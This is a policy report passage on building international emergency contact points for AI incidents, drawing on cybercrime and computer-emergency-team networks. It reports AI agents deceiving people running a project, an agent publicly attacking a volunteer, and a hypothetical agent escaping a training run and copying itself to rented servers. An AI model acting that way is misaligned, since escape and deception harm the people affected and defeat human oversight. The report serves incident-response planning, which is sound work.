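Dougherty lists only four requirements for a contact: round-the-clock availability, basic English, basic technical skills, and knowledge of the country's own laws and policies. Knowing the laws and policies matters as much as the technical skills, because the contact has to know what a company will do the same night without a court order. The founders deliberately wrote few rules, and members promise only their best efforts.

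The low bar helped the cybercrime network grow. Kirk's *Cooperation in fighting cybercrime* (2006) puts its membership at about 18 by 2001. It had 70 members by about 2014, and the Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024) reports 101, with Seychelles the latest to join. An earlier Council of Europe evaluation, *The functioning of 24/7 points of contact for cybercrime* (2009), lists contact points in Portugal, Brazil, Russia and every current member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes except Kenya. Brazil would not receive an alert sent only to the International Network's members, but foreign police have had a number to call there for well over fifteen years. The 2009 list also includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, but not mainland China.

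### How the directory became a treaty duty

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001 by the Council of Europe (which is separate from the EU), turned the G8's arrangement into a legal duty. Article 35 requires every party to name a contact point available around the clock, ensure it can communicate quickly with the others, and provide trained and equipped staff. The contact point must give technical advice, preserve data, collect evidence and help locate suspects, or get another office to do so. According to Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2024), no other network legally obliges its members to provide such a service.

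The convention's drafters noted that they were building on a network that already worked. The treaty was signed less than four years after the first contacts started work, and it came into force in 2004. The informal network, which the US Justice Department still manages, carried on alongside it. The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) reports that 81 parties to the treaty had contact points by November 2025. The informal network still has more members.

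The Network has no mandate for emergency contact points, but this history suggests that its members could start a list without a mandate and add it to a treaty later. They would need a suitable treaty, though. Article 35 is only one provision in a convention that governments wanted because it made countries outlaw the same computer crimes and gave their police similar powers.

Treaties are also slow when they involve sharing information. A second protocol to the convention, open for signature since May 2022, would let contact points seek stored data from a foreign company in an emergency without the full legal procedure. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* counts 52 signatures by December 2025 but only two ratifications. Governments evidently find it easier to agree to run contact points than to agree on what information those contact points may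 share.

### A request from Lisbon

Suppose Portuguese police learn on Saturday that the agent threatening the Lisbon firm is running on servers rented from a company in Virginia. The officer in charge calls the Portuguese contact point, a cybercrime unit in the judicial police, and that unit calls its counterpart in the US Justice Department. Under Article 29 of the convention, Portugal's request to preserve data has to give the authority making it, the suspected offence and the main facts. It also has to identify the data and, if possible, who holds it, explain why preservation is necessary, and state that a formal request will follow.

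The American lawyers can ask the company to preserve the data without going to a judge. In 2008 the Italian and Dutch contact points needed approval from a prosecutor or a judge, although the Dutch could get approval and carry out the request within a few hours. Norway reported getting data preserved in one to three hours, even though it required a signed and stamped letter.

The data then has to be kept for at least 60 days while Portugal prepares its formal request. The United States may refuse only if it considers the offence political or sees a threat to its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. If the records show that the agent came through a provider in a third country, Article 30 requires the United States to give Portugal enough information to identify that provider. Article 30 would be very useful for following an agent between rented servers, but the Council of Europe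 found in 2009 that countries had hardly used it.

The procedure would help the Portuguese investigate but would not protect the pumps. Preserving a copy of the logs leaves the server running, and reading the copy usually requires the formal request. In 2009, such requests typically took six months or more to answer.

The procedure also depends on a criminal investigation. The convention's offence of illegal access covers intentional acts, and an agent's accidental escape from a training run may not involve a criminal. Portuguese police could still open a case, because on Saturday morning they would not know whether a person had sent the agent. But if the developer called at noon to say the escape was an accident, the legal basis for further requests might weaken while the agent was still active. An AI contact point needs a trigger that works whether or not anyone has committed a crime.

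### Wrong addresses and quiet desks

The 2009 evaluation found that a legal duty to have a contact point did not guarantee a useful one. Emails to some addresses in the directory bounced. Some contacts used personal web accounts, which raised doubts about security. Senders complained that nobody confirmed receiving their requests. In many countries, the relevant authorities did not know what the contact point did, or even that it existed. One office did not know that its government had named it as the contact point when ratifying the convention.

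More than half of the countries in the directory also lacked a law allowing them to preserve data quickly, which was the main thing a caller was likely to ask for. Some of these countries had ratified the treaty.

The directory included both large offices and a few individuals with phones. Six contact points described their arrangements in 2008 as follows:

| Contact point | Staff | Outside office hours |
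|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 lawyers | One lawyer on duty |
| Norway | 40 | A permanent police desk calls the specialists |
| Netherlands | 30 | Staff on call |
| Romania (prosecutors) | 5 | Chief prosecutor reachable by email |
| Bulgaria | 2 | Email and mobile phones |
| Italy | 2 | Smartphones and laptops |

A two-person arrangement costs very little and makes personal trust easier, but it can fail when either person changes jobs. A large office lasts longer, but callers may not know anyone there. The Council of Europe recommended a specialised office where callers know a few people by name. Norway's model, in which a police desk takes the calls, would probably suit the smaller AI institutes best.

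Use of the network was uneven. Fourteen contact points reported sending about 540 requests between January 2007 and October 2008, and the United States sent roughly 450 of them. Several countries had never sent or received one. Even active members such as France and Romania handled fewer than ten a year, because most of their international cases went through slower channels. An AI emergency line would probably get even fewer requests, so its staff would get little practice from real calls.

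The Council of Europe now messages the contact points twice a year to test whether they respond, and it circulates corrections to the directory. In a test on 7 June 2023, over 90 per cent of the parties replied within 24 hours and all of them within 30. This is a large improvement on bounced emails and fast enough for data that a company will keep for a week, but it would be far too slow for something like the Hugging Face breach. The AI contact points would need a similar test by telephone as well as email, with a time limit measured in minutes.

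Despite regular tests, the network is not well known inside police forces. In a 2023 survey cited by Eurojust, 40 per cent of EU law enforcement officers did not know whether their own department had used it. Australia's nine-day delay over the Medicare email suggests that AI contact points would need to put at least as much effort into explaining their role at home as abroad.

### Emergency teams after the Morris worm

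Computer emergency teams do work closer to that of an AI contact point, because their purpose is to limit damage. They began after 2 November 1988, when a program released by a graduate student, Robert Morris, spread to thousands of computers and brought much of the internet to a halt. Researchers at American universities worked for two days to stop it, relying on old friendships. Even so, Slayton and Clarke (2020) recount in *Trusting Infrastructure* that some wondered whether a proposed fix was really a virus, or whether the person on the line was really from MIT, a worry the duty officer in Lisbon would share.

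The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding a coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its main job was to be a trusted point of contact for computer emergencies, available 24 hours a day. DARPA announced it on 6 December 1988, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week it had four part-time staff. Some of them, including an engineer named Mark Zajicek, had no experience of computer security. Zajicek answered the phone, wrote down what callers told him and passed it to people who understood it.

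This division of labour would suit AI, because model experts don't have to answer the phone if somebody reliable can take an accurate message and knows whom to wake. A 1998 CERT/CC handbook ranked willingness to follow procedures and deal professionally with callers well above technical experience. A testing institute would probably choose the wrong night staff if it hired them the way it hires researchers.

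A single team in Pittsburgh was not enough when another worm, WANK, infected computers in several countries in October 1989. Analysts at different sites studied it separately and made small errors that hid that they all had the same program. An AI agent active in several countries could cause the same confusion. Eleven teams formed a joint system in 1990, which became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992.

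### Sponsors, labels and drills

FIRST could not rely for long on its members knowing one another, so it required existing members to vouch for new ones. A current member had to nominate the applicant, and at least two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve the application. The applicant also had to explain whom it served, how to reach it, and how it would protect confidential messages.

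Sponsorship builds trust but limits coverage. When NIST announced FIRST in March 1993, 16 of its 21 teams were American and the other five European. Japanese and South Korean teams joined in 1998, South American teams in 2002 and African teams only in 2010. FIRST now has more than 820 teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). But an AI alert system that took twenty years to reach Africa would leave out many of the places where harm could occur. The police network's four simple requirements would be a better entry test for the basic list, and sponsorship could be required for a smaller group that shares secrets.

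Once a team belongs, senders still need to control what it does with their messages. FIRST maintains the standard labels for this, the Traffic Light Protocol. In its current version the labels mean the following:

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
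| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share an alert more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. The labels are quick to apply, but a tired officer can easily choose the wrong one. If Washington marked the Lisbon alert red, the Portuguese duty officer could not forward it to the water contractor without asking Washington first. Amber would let the officer warn the firm, if the firm counted as a client. An AI alert could avoid this problem by having one label for the whole message and a separate line that anyone at risk may see, such as "change these passwords now".

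The labels also rely only on promises between specialists, so they would not remove the legal obstacles the Network's members face in sharing secrets.

The teams also practise with invented incidents. Asia-Pacific teams hold a yearly drill in which they receive evidence of an attack, analyse it and contact each other to stop it. The drill tests judgement and communication together, unlike the Network's joint exercises.

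Much of the trust came from less formal contact. Slayton and Clarke describe European training courses that originally lasted two days. The organisers added a social evening after participants asked for more time to get to know each other. Andrew Cormack, who led the British academic team, still doubted that trust would extend beyond regional groups.

A European attempt at central coordination supports that doubt. EuroCERT, a pilot run from Britain between 1997 and 1999, was supposed to keep contact details and pass on reports of cross-border incidents. Some national teams thought it too top-down and saw it as a competitor. They also disagreed about whether it should only forward messages or also help with the response. It closed when its funding was about to end, and the teams replaced it with meetings and an accreditation service. A host for AI contact points would face the same disagreement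 unless its members agreed on its tasks before it opened.

### China inside a technical network

Unlike the Network, the computer emergency teams have included China. In February 2003, 15 teams from 12 economies founded the Asia-Pacific group, APCERT, at a meeting in Taipei. China's national team, CNCERT, was one of the founders. The group refers to "economies", the term used in Asia-Pacific trade talks, so teams from China and Taiwan can both belong without the group having to settle Taiwan's political status.

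APCERT helps during real incidents, partly because its members work in many languages and its staff have translated messages between them. A new team could apply to join as a general member and was accepted if nobody on the steering committee objected within seven days. It paid no fee because Japan's team ran the secretariat and in effect covered the cost. One willing AI institute could support a contact list in the same way.

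The national teams of China, Japan and South Korea have also held their own regular meetings since the early 2010s, although relations between Beijing and Tokyo were poor for much of that time. The teams have a practical reason to keep meeting. If computers in one country are attacking another, the victim's team needs a contact in the first country who can get those computers disconnected, however badly their governments get along.

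This is the best precedent for working with China on AI incidents. It probably succeeded because the subject was narrow and each side regularly needed the other's help. Both could also be true of an exchange of warnings about escaped agents, whereas joint work on testing the most capable models would raise suspicions about who was learning from whom. The computer emergency teams in Tokyo and Seoul already know whom to call at CNCERT, so Japan or South Korea might be able to pass an urgent AI warning to Beijing before any formal AI channel exists.

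### Huawei and the Russian teams

In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on a list that barred it from doing business with American companies. FIRST is registered in the United States and had to obey. Its executive director, Chris Gibson, believed that companies such as Huawei should be able to take part, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. But FIRST suspended Huawei that September on legal advice. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2019), the difficulty was that nobody was sure whether information shared among members counted as a restricted export.

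Huawei lost access to discussions of threats and to an automated system for sharing information about malware. TechNode (2019) pointed out that this could put a vast number of Huawei's users at risk. They lived in many countries and had no part in the dispute. FIRST had not excluded China as such, since Alibaba, another Chinese company, was also a member.

The suspension outlasted the original confusion. *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020) explains that in June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed companies to share certain technology with Huawei without a licence when developing international standards. The rule responded to requests from industry and did not address emergencies. Huawei's entry in the directory of TF-CSIRT, the European forum of emergency teams, was last updated in November 2025 and still showed it outside FIRST.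 TF-CSIRT had declined to accredit Huawei's team in 2020 and again in 2024. In 2021 the team instead joined a grouping of African teams and teams from Muslim-majority countries.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused a wider break. According to TF-CSIRT, the European forum suspended the accreditation of RU-CERT, a Russian team accredited since 2005, four days after the invasion began. FIRST then suspended Russian and Belarusian teams. CovertAction Magazine, which is sympathetic to Moscow, names RU-CERT and the Russian central bank's team among them. Kaspersky (2022), a Russian security company whose industrial team received a suspension letter, objected that the decision called the principle of trust into question and would hurt the whole profession.

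Kaspersky had a point. Attackers can use Russian servers whether or not Russian teams belong to FIRST, and foreign teams may now find it harder to get those servers shut down. But members also had reason for caution, because a team that shared an unpatched flaw with Russian colleagues in March 2022 could not be confident that the flaw would not be used in the war. Brookings reports that Positive Technologies, a large Russian security company with a role in the state's cyber response programme, hosted events where Russian intelligence services recruited.

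FIRST membership gives a team access to private discussions as well as contact details. The host of an AI contact network could separate the two. During a conflict, it could suspend a government from meetings and shared files but keep its duty desk in the directory, so that either side could still warn the other about an AI agent that threatened a hospital.

The host's location would also matter. If UK AISI kept the list, British sanctions could determine who stayed on it, as American export rules did at FIRST. Governments can write exemptions, as the American rule on standards shows, but that rule came more than a year after Huawei's listing. A delay that long would make an exemption useless during an emergency.

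### Responders and testers

Police units and emergency teams already handled urgent cases at home before they joined an international list, which gave them colleagues to call. This is the biggest difference between their networks and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Most AI institutes study models in planned tests, so a directory would connect staff who, on most nights, have no means of responding to an emergency.

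Emergency teams also know whom they serve. A national team may look after a country's networks, and a company's team looks after its customers, so each has people who expect to report trouble to it. Few people outside the AI companies would think of calling an AI safety institute, and the Medicare portal's staff had no reason to.

Companies are full members of FIRST, which gives a government team a direct route to the engineers who can fix a product. By September 1996, companies supplied 39 per cent of FIRST's teams. The Network's members are all governments. An AI contact system would work better if the main developers had their own duty desks on the list, perhaps with access only to alerts about their own models.

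The older teams can help less with predicting what an AI system will do next. They are used to malicious software that somebody can take apart and flaws that a vendor can patch. An AI agent may change its plan when a defender blocks it, and perhaps nobody can fully explain why. The institutes' experience of reading logs and testing models would be most useful to a duty officer in these cases.

Besides putting its analysts on call for an emergency team, an institute could apply to join FIRST itself. Australia's institute could ask the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which is already a member, to sponsor it. The application would have to state whom the institute serves, how to reach it and how it protects confidential messages.

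## Proposals for giving the Network an emergency role

An institute that joined FIRST would enter a system that emergency teams already run. Several authors have instead proposed that governments handle AI emergencies through the institutes' own Network. Others would give the job to diplomats or the OECD, with the institutes serving at most as expert advisers.

### The Network as host

*Safer together*, published by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society shortly before the Network's launch in San Francisco, proposed that the institutes agree on protocols for sharing data, evaluating models jointly and communicating in an emergency. They could then respond together when an AI system failed or someone broke into one. It also suggested that some institutes specialise in incident response and others in testing, so that Kenya, for example, would not have to build everything Britain has.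 But it warned that a political quarrel could cut members off from the specialist they relied on. Washington's hold on new models later cut Britain off in much the same way.

The Future Society also compared three kinds of secretariat. Members could take turns running it, as the G7 countries do, one country could host it permanently, or an international organisation such as the OECD could host it. Rotation looks worst for an emergency line, because callers need a number that stays the same and staff who remember the last incident. An international organisation could offer legal immunity, easing the worry that a firm might sue over a false alarm, and could collect contributions in proportion to GDP. The Future Society expected such organisations to be slow, which is a fair criticism of their policymaking, but an emergency desk inside one could still answer calls quickly.

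Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* makes the most ambitious proposal. It calls for a Rapid Response Network whose institutes would be bound to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed a border. Governments would also sign agreements requiring them to respond to each other's notifications as far as their own laws allow. The Network would bring the parties together, provided China's counterpart joined.

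The plan's evidence is the case of xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, French investigators raided offices in Paris, and xAI complied country by country. This is weak evidence for contact points, because governments learned of the problem within days without any alert but lacked power over a company abroad. The proposed deadline is also too long for an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face.

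Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) makes a more cautious case, drawing on the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19. It says governments should give the institutes formal roles in crisis response and calls the Network "likely the most viable" home for rapid-response teams. These teams would diagnose a threat, try to stop it getting worse and, ideally, help governments coordinate. They would start among allies that already share intelligence.

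Sending a team of experts is a different job from answering a call at night, and it comes later. Chatham House chose the institutes for their joint research, skilled staff and agreements with developers, which suit an expert team better than a contact point. Starting with allies would also leave out Brazil in the Lisbon example. The American institute does not yet meet Chatham House's two conditions, which are that politicians settle the rival claims of other national agencies and secure the institutes' legitimacy and funding.

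### The institutes as advisers

The OECD is the most obvious rival host. At a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said that a common framework for reporting AI incidents could grow into an international AI incident response centre, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The OECD has a treaty, a budget and permanent staff, none of which the Network has. But it mostly writes policy and collects data, and China is not a member of either body. Digital Watch lists the centre's legal authority among the questions the panel left open.

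logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations on Substack, gives an institute a smaller part. The State Department would lead on the American side and CAISI would support it. Existing lines between the two countries lack people who can judge what an AI incident means, and the military telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Beijing also left calls on the leaders' hotline unanswered after the embassy bombing of 1999 and the aircraft collision of 2001. An expert on the line would help with the first of these problems but not with a government that refuses to pick up.

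| Proposal | Who would run the emergency work | What the institutes would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safer together* | The Network | Agree protocols; some specialise in incidents | Members may stop cooperating |
| Just Security | The Network, with China | Exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours | Needs binding commitments |
| Chatham House | The Network, starting with allies | Supply rapid-response teams | Leaves out many states at risk |
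| Cormann | A centre growing out of OECD work | Not specified | Unsettled legal authority |
| logogram | Diplomats, for one pair of countries | Advise on what an incident means | Covers only the US and China |

An institute can start advising its own foreign ministry or cybersecurity agency as soon as the two agree, whereas hosting emergency contact points requires the consent of all ten Network members. Chatham House also says the UN's digital technology office could have a role in writing protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which the institutes could help draft.

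### Eight questions in order

Emergency contact points will need rules for deciding which incidents concern other countries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full the criteria that earlier sections drew on. Gomez, Ball and colleagues began with 27 possible considerations and kept eight, which an official works through in a fixed order.

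| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | If no, discard; if unclear, keep the case open and investigate |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | The framework excludes no field, so the case goes on |
| 3 | Is it AI help with weapons of mass destruction, uncontained theft of a powerful model's weights, or loss of control by the developer? | If yes, escalate at once |
| 4 | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | If yes, assess them together |
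| 5 | Has harm of a recognised kind reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If yes, escalate |
| 6 | Does stopping or answering its spread require other countries? | Escalate or "alert", depending on the spread |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? | If yes, escalate |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that could have been severe and could happen elsewhere? | If yes, "alert"; if no, discard |

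In the sixth step, the official escalates if harm is confirmed in two countries. If harm is still spreading across borders, the official escalates when stopping it requires action abroad or the damage cannot be undone, and otherwise issues an "alert".

The fourth step depends on time limits for counting incidents as related: about 30 days if they share a technical cause, such as the same model, about 60 if they involve a similar setting or group of users, and about 90 if different models behave similarly. Gomez and colleagues concede that a single company can reliably spot only the technical links. Finding the others requires a central body that sees reports from many developers. A host could fill this role, but they do not say who that should be.

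The criteria leave out the attacker's intention because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. A contact point could therefore use them even if no one had committed a crime, which the police network's procedure does not allow.

They measure irreversible harm by *D*, the share of the earlier state of affairs that nobody can restore, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). An official asks in turn whether anyone can stop the process causing harm, regain control of the system, restore the technology and repair the damage to society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for the later stages as well. The true value is rarely known at first, so the official starts with the highest value consistent with the first reports and lowers it if later reports are better. An official who starts too low may discover the mistake only after losing the chance to act.

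### One case through the framework

In September 2025 Anthropic found that a state-sponsored group linked to China was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. The agent worked largely on its own to search for weaknesses, write attack code and extract data, with people stepping in at a few important points. Anthropic then disrupted the campaign.

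The case passes the first step because AI was clearly a cause, and the second because the framework covers state espionage. It does not trigger the third because nobody had stolen the model's weights or received help with a weapon of mass destruction, and Anthropic could still shut the accounts down. At the fourth step, the researchers found no earlier pattern. At the fifth, they rated the harm to infrastructure and privacy at level 4, so the case escalates.

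The result looks robust. If an official had rated the harm at level 3, the case would have moved to the sixth step, where confirmed harm in two countries would have been enough. But the official would have needed to know what had happened inside the victims' networks. Anthropic was the developer, detector, investigator and publisher, and outsiders could not check its central claims.

The Lisbon alert escalates sooner, at the third step, because it involves a loss of control. This happens before anyone has measured any harm. An engineer could supply the necessary facts in one phone call.

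### What the ten test cases left untested

Contact points would need that shortcut more than any other part of the framework, but none of the ten test incidents used it. The alleged ricin plot would have used it only in a variant where an AI was confirmed to have helped. Five cases escalated through later steps, and three of those (a Russian influence campaign, the related poisoning of training data, and psychological harm to chatbot users) had built up over months or years. The test therefore shows fairly well how the framework sorts slow harms, but very little about how it would work in a sudden emergency.

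The published rules do not support one of the three discards. The researchers discarded Israel's reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza because it was military, although their second step excludes no field. They rated its severity at level 5, the highest in the set. If they had applied the rule as written, they would have escalated six cases and discarded two. A contact network would have to decide whether to include military cases before its first drill, because some governments will refuse to discuss military systems.

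The eighth step worked well in two cases. It produced an "alert" when security researchers found an exposed database with about 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents; the owner secured the database within hours. It produced another when, in February 2026, an agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code for a software project. Five months later, agents at UK AISI tried to deceive the people running another project. A short note to government testers about the February case might have led someone to reconsider giving agents open internet access.

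The framework worked worst for psychological harm and manipulation, where Gomez and colleagues call the severity scale "essentially non-functional". The framework also has no way to handle continuous harm. OpenAI's figures suggested that around 500,000 people a week showed signs of conditions such as mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT, so under the framework this case would stay escalated indefinitely. Gomez and colleagues recommend escalating when such a figure rises sharply above its usual level. An emergency phone line could leave most of these cases to regulators.

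Missing information was a problem in nearly every case, and developers held most of it. The sixth step also requires judging whether the affected country can cope without help, but no one has collected the data needed to do so. Members could start by each filling in a one-page form on what they can do at night.

### Twenty-four hours for companies

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, proposes that American law require AI developers to notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The company and the agency would each name a contact. The company would call a phone line or send a form to an inbox, both monitored around the clock, and describe what happened, what effects it had and what the company has done about it.

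Ortega's best idea is to count as an incident any event that weakens a claim in a company's "national security case". The company would write this document before releasing a model, as a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. If a company had claimed that its agents could not leave a test environment, the engineer in California would only have to check the logs against that claim. The engineer would not have to judge whether harm was imminent, which California's law requires for its 24-hour deadline.

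Companies could respond by promising as little as possible. Ortega suggests the agency review each document before release and insist on certain broad claims. The plan also does not say how strong the evidence against a claim must be, and a company's lawyers could spend hours on that question.

A larger gap is that the plan covers only publicly released models. OpenAI was running its agents internally in both of the 2026 breaches, and the Lisbon agent escaped from a training run. Ortega allows that companies could write such documents for internal use too, and after 2026 it would be hard to justify leaving internal use out.

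The 24-hour limit is a compromise between reporting quickly and knowing what happened. Ortega takes it partly from American rules for laboratories, but nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours, depending on severity, and airlines must report accidents immediately. Varying the limit by severity, as the nuclear rules do, seems better for AI. A company could have one hour to report an agent it cannot stop and 24 hours to report an event it has already contained.

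### What the recipient must be able to do

A prompt report helps only if the government that receives it can respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) pointed out that reporting laws assume the recipient can attribute an incident, contain it and repair the damage. The government has to receive the company's information, verify it, act on it and, if necessary, compel action.

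The institutes are best at verifying, and a network of them would need other agencies for most of the rest.

Mengesha and colleagues examined which abilities a government must prepare in advance. They listed 65, such as cutting off a deployed model or mobilising institutions, and rated 13 of them against imagined crises involving loss of control, biology, cyberattack and concentration of power. They judged that a competent government could usually improvise only one of the 13. Some loss-of-control crises required 12 of the 13 at once, so they warned that a recipient with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing".

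That warning seems too strong for contact points. A government that cannot shut down a rented server in another country can still tell a firm in Lisbon to change its passwords. The evidence is also thin, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, because their own team did the rating and nobody rated any ability more than twice.

Their comparison of different priorities is more useful. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of them. But when they counted only abilities that could change the course of a crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of the scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share. Good contacts would therefore help in many emergencies but end few of them, so governments should not fund contact points with money meant for the ability to shut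 systems down.

They recommend two steps that take few resources. The first is to name a lead institution, and if possible an office within it, for each type of crisis. The second is to check which relationships with developers and allies would hold up in a crisis. Each entry on a contact list could then show who takes over a case about a pathogen, a cyberattack or an escaped agent, so the person answering the phone wouldn't have to work that out during the call.

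### How many people it takes

The estimate of five people for a round-the-clock desk assumes that each provides about 33 hours of duty a week after leave and training (168 ÷ 33 ≈ 5.1). Ten members with a desk each would need about 51 people to answer calls that might come a few times a year. That is more than four times the whole staff of the American institute in 2024.

Three regional desks could instead split the day into eight-hour shifts. In winter, staff in Singapore could work from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. local time and then hand over to London, which would hand over eight hours later to Ottawa for a shift from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time. Nobody would work at night. The desks would cover the same 168 hours a week, so they would need about five people. Each desk would need 1.7 people to fill its 56 hours, so in practice the members would hire two per desk, or six in all. The sixth person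 would be useful because two people provide 66 hours a week, which leaves each desk ten hours for handovers.

| Arrangement | New desk staff | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A desk in each of the ten members | About 51 | A single place that sees every alert |
| One central desk | About 5 | Someone on call in each state; staff willing to work nights |
| Three regional desks | 5 on paper, 6 in practice | Someone on call in each state; 21 safe handovers a week |
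| Direct calls between existing cybersecurity desks | Few or none | AI analysts on call; a single place that sees every alert |

In the Lisbon example, it would be 2.40 on Saturday afternoon in Singapore when the California company discovered the escape. A duty officer in Singapore could take a call from Washington at once, but would then need someone to answer in Portugal, where it would be 7.40 in the morning, and in Brazil, where it would be the middle of the night. With regional desks, the members would not have to pay for ten separate operations to receive alerts. But the desks cannot change a firm's passwords or wake a water minister, so every state on the list still needs a person on call.

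That person does not have to sit at a desk. Where a cybersecurity agency already has night staff, only the AI analysts need an on-call rota. Direct calls between such agencies are the cheapest option. The six salaries for the regional desks would be justified only if the staff spotted connections between incidents, kept the list correct and helped countries that have nobody to interpret an alert.

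### The least the members would have to agree

A first agreement could fit on a page:

1. Each member names an office that answers at all hours, and a second office in case the first fails. It corrects its entry within a day of any change.
2. A first alert contains what the sender has seen, how sure the sender is, who may be in danger, what they should do now and whom to call back. The recipient acknowledges it within 15 minutes.
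3. Each alert carries one of the standard sharing labels, and the sender marks any line that the recipient may pass to people in danger.
4. Each government allows its duty officer to send those facts without asking anyone first. It also promises not to use an alert as evidence against the sender or the company that supplied the information.
5. The members test the line by telephone every month without warning, and hold a longer drill twice a year.

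The institutes' directors could probably settle the first three points and the fifth at one meeting. For the message, they could borrow terms from OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), so that an alert and the later report describe the same event in the same words. The alert should be much shorter than the report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May 2026, similarly separates the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal notices to a government body and from the response to an incident. If members tried to cover all three in one agreement, they would not finish negotiating before the next agent escaped.

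Material for the drills already exists. Mengesha and colleagues note that allies can share a library of imagined crises without secrecy problems, because it contains no intelligence. One of their examples, an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers, closely resembles the Lisbon case. Chatham House also recommends exercises of this kind. The members could run their first one with only a list of telephone numbers.

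The fourth point is the hardest because it needs action by ministers and sometimes parliaments. Chatham House suggests drafting agreements before a crisis so that they are ready to sign. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, for which American negotiators had a full draft years before other governments were willing to adopt one. The Network's members could prepare a treaty on liability and confidentiality in the same way. They shouldn't wait for a crisis to adopt the contact list, though, because it would then be too late to help in the first serious emergency.

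### The Manchester Compact

Ministers might take up the fourth point if their leaders asked them to, and a British plan could lead to such a request. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027 (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that countries must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

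UK Prime Minister Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's subjects. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he cited evidence of AI assistance in a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before.

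A commitment to incident reporting could lead to contact points but does not require them. A government could satisfy it by publishing an annual summary or by making companies write to a regulator within two weeks. The Compact would need one more sentence, committing each government to name an office that can receive an urgent warning about an AI system at any hour. The police network is a good precedent, since it began when G8 ministers made much the same promise in 1997.

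The G20 would also improve coverage. It includes China, Brazil and India, none of which belongs to the Network, and the EU represents Portugal there. Singapore and Kenya are the only Network members without their own G20 seats, and Britain could invite both.

The G20 decides by consensus and cannot bind its members. The American support that Krasodomski considers necessary is also doubtful, since Trump rejected global AI rules 11 days before Burnham spoke. A contact list has a better chance than most of the Compact, since it would not restrict what companies build and the two powers have already promised each other a channel. It will be much harder to persuade Washington to accept independent safety checks. Britain could protect the list by offering it as a separate text that governments can accept even if they reject the rest.

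If China agreed to join a list of emergency contact points, leaders would have to reconsider who should host it. China would be unlikely to want its number on a list kept by a network that it does not belong to and that is coordinated from London. Leaders could give the list to a different body and ask the Network's institutes to advise it, or they could let each government publish its own number without a host for now.

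The Compact could delay the legal work. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. A British duty officer's right to share a company's secrets has to come from British rules, whatever the G20 decides. The government's planned cybersecurity legislation might establish that right sooner. Burnham is also due to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could decide well before the summit what a British official may tell Lisbon without asking anyone first.
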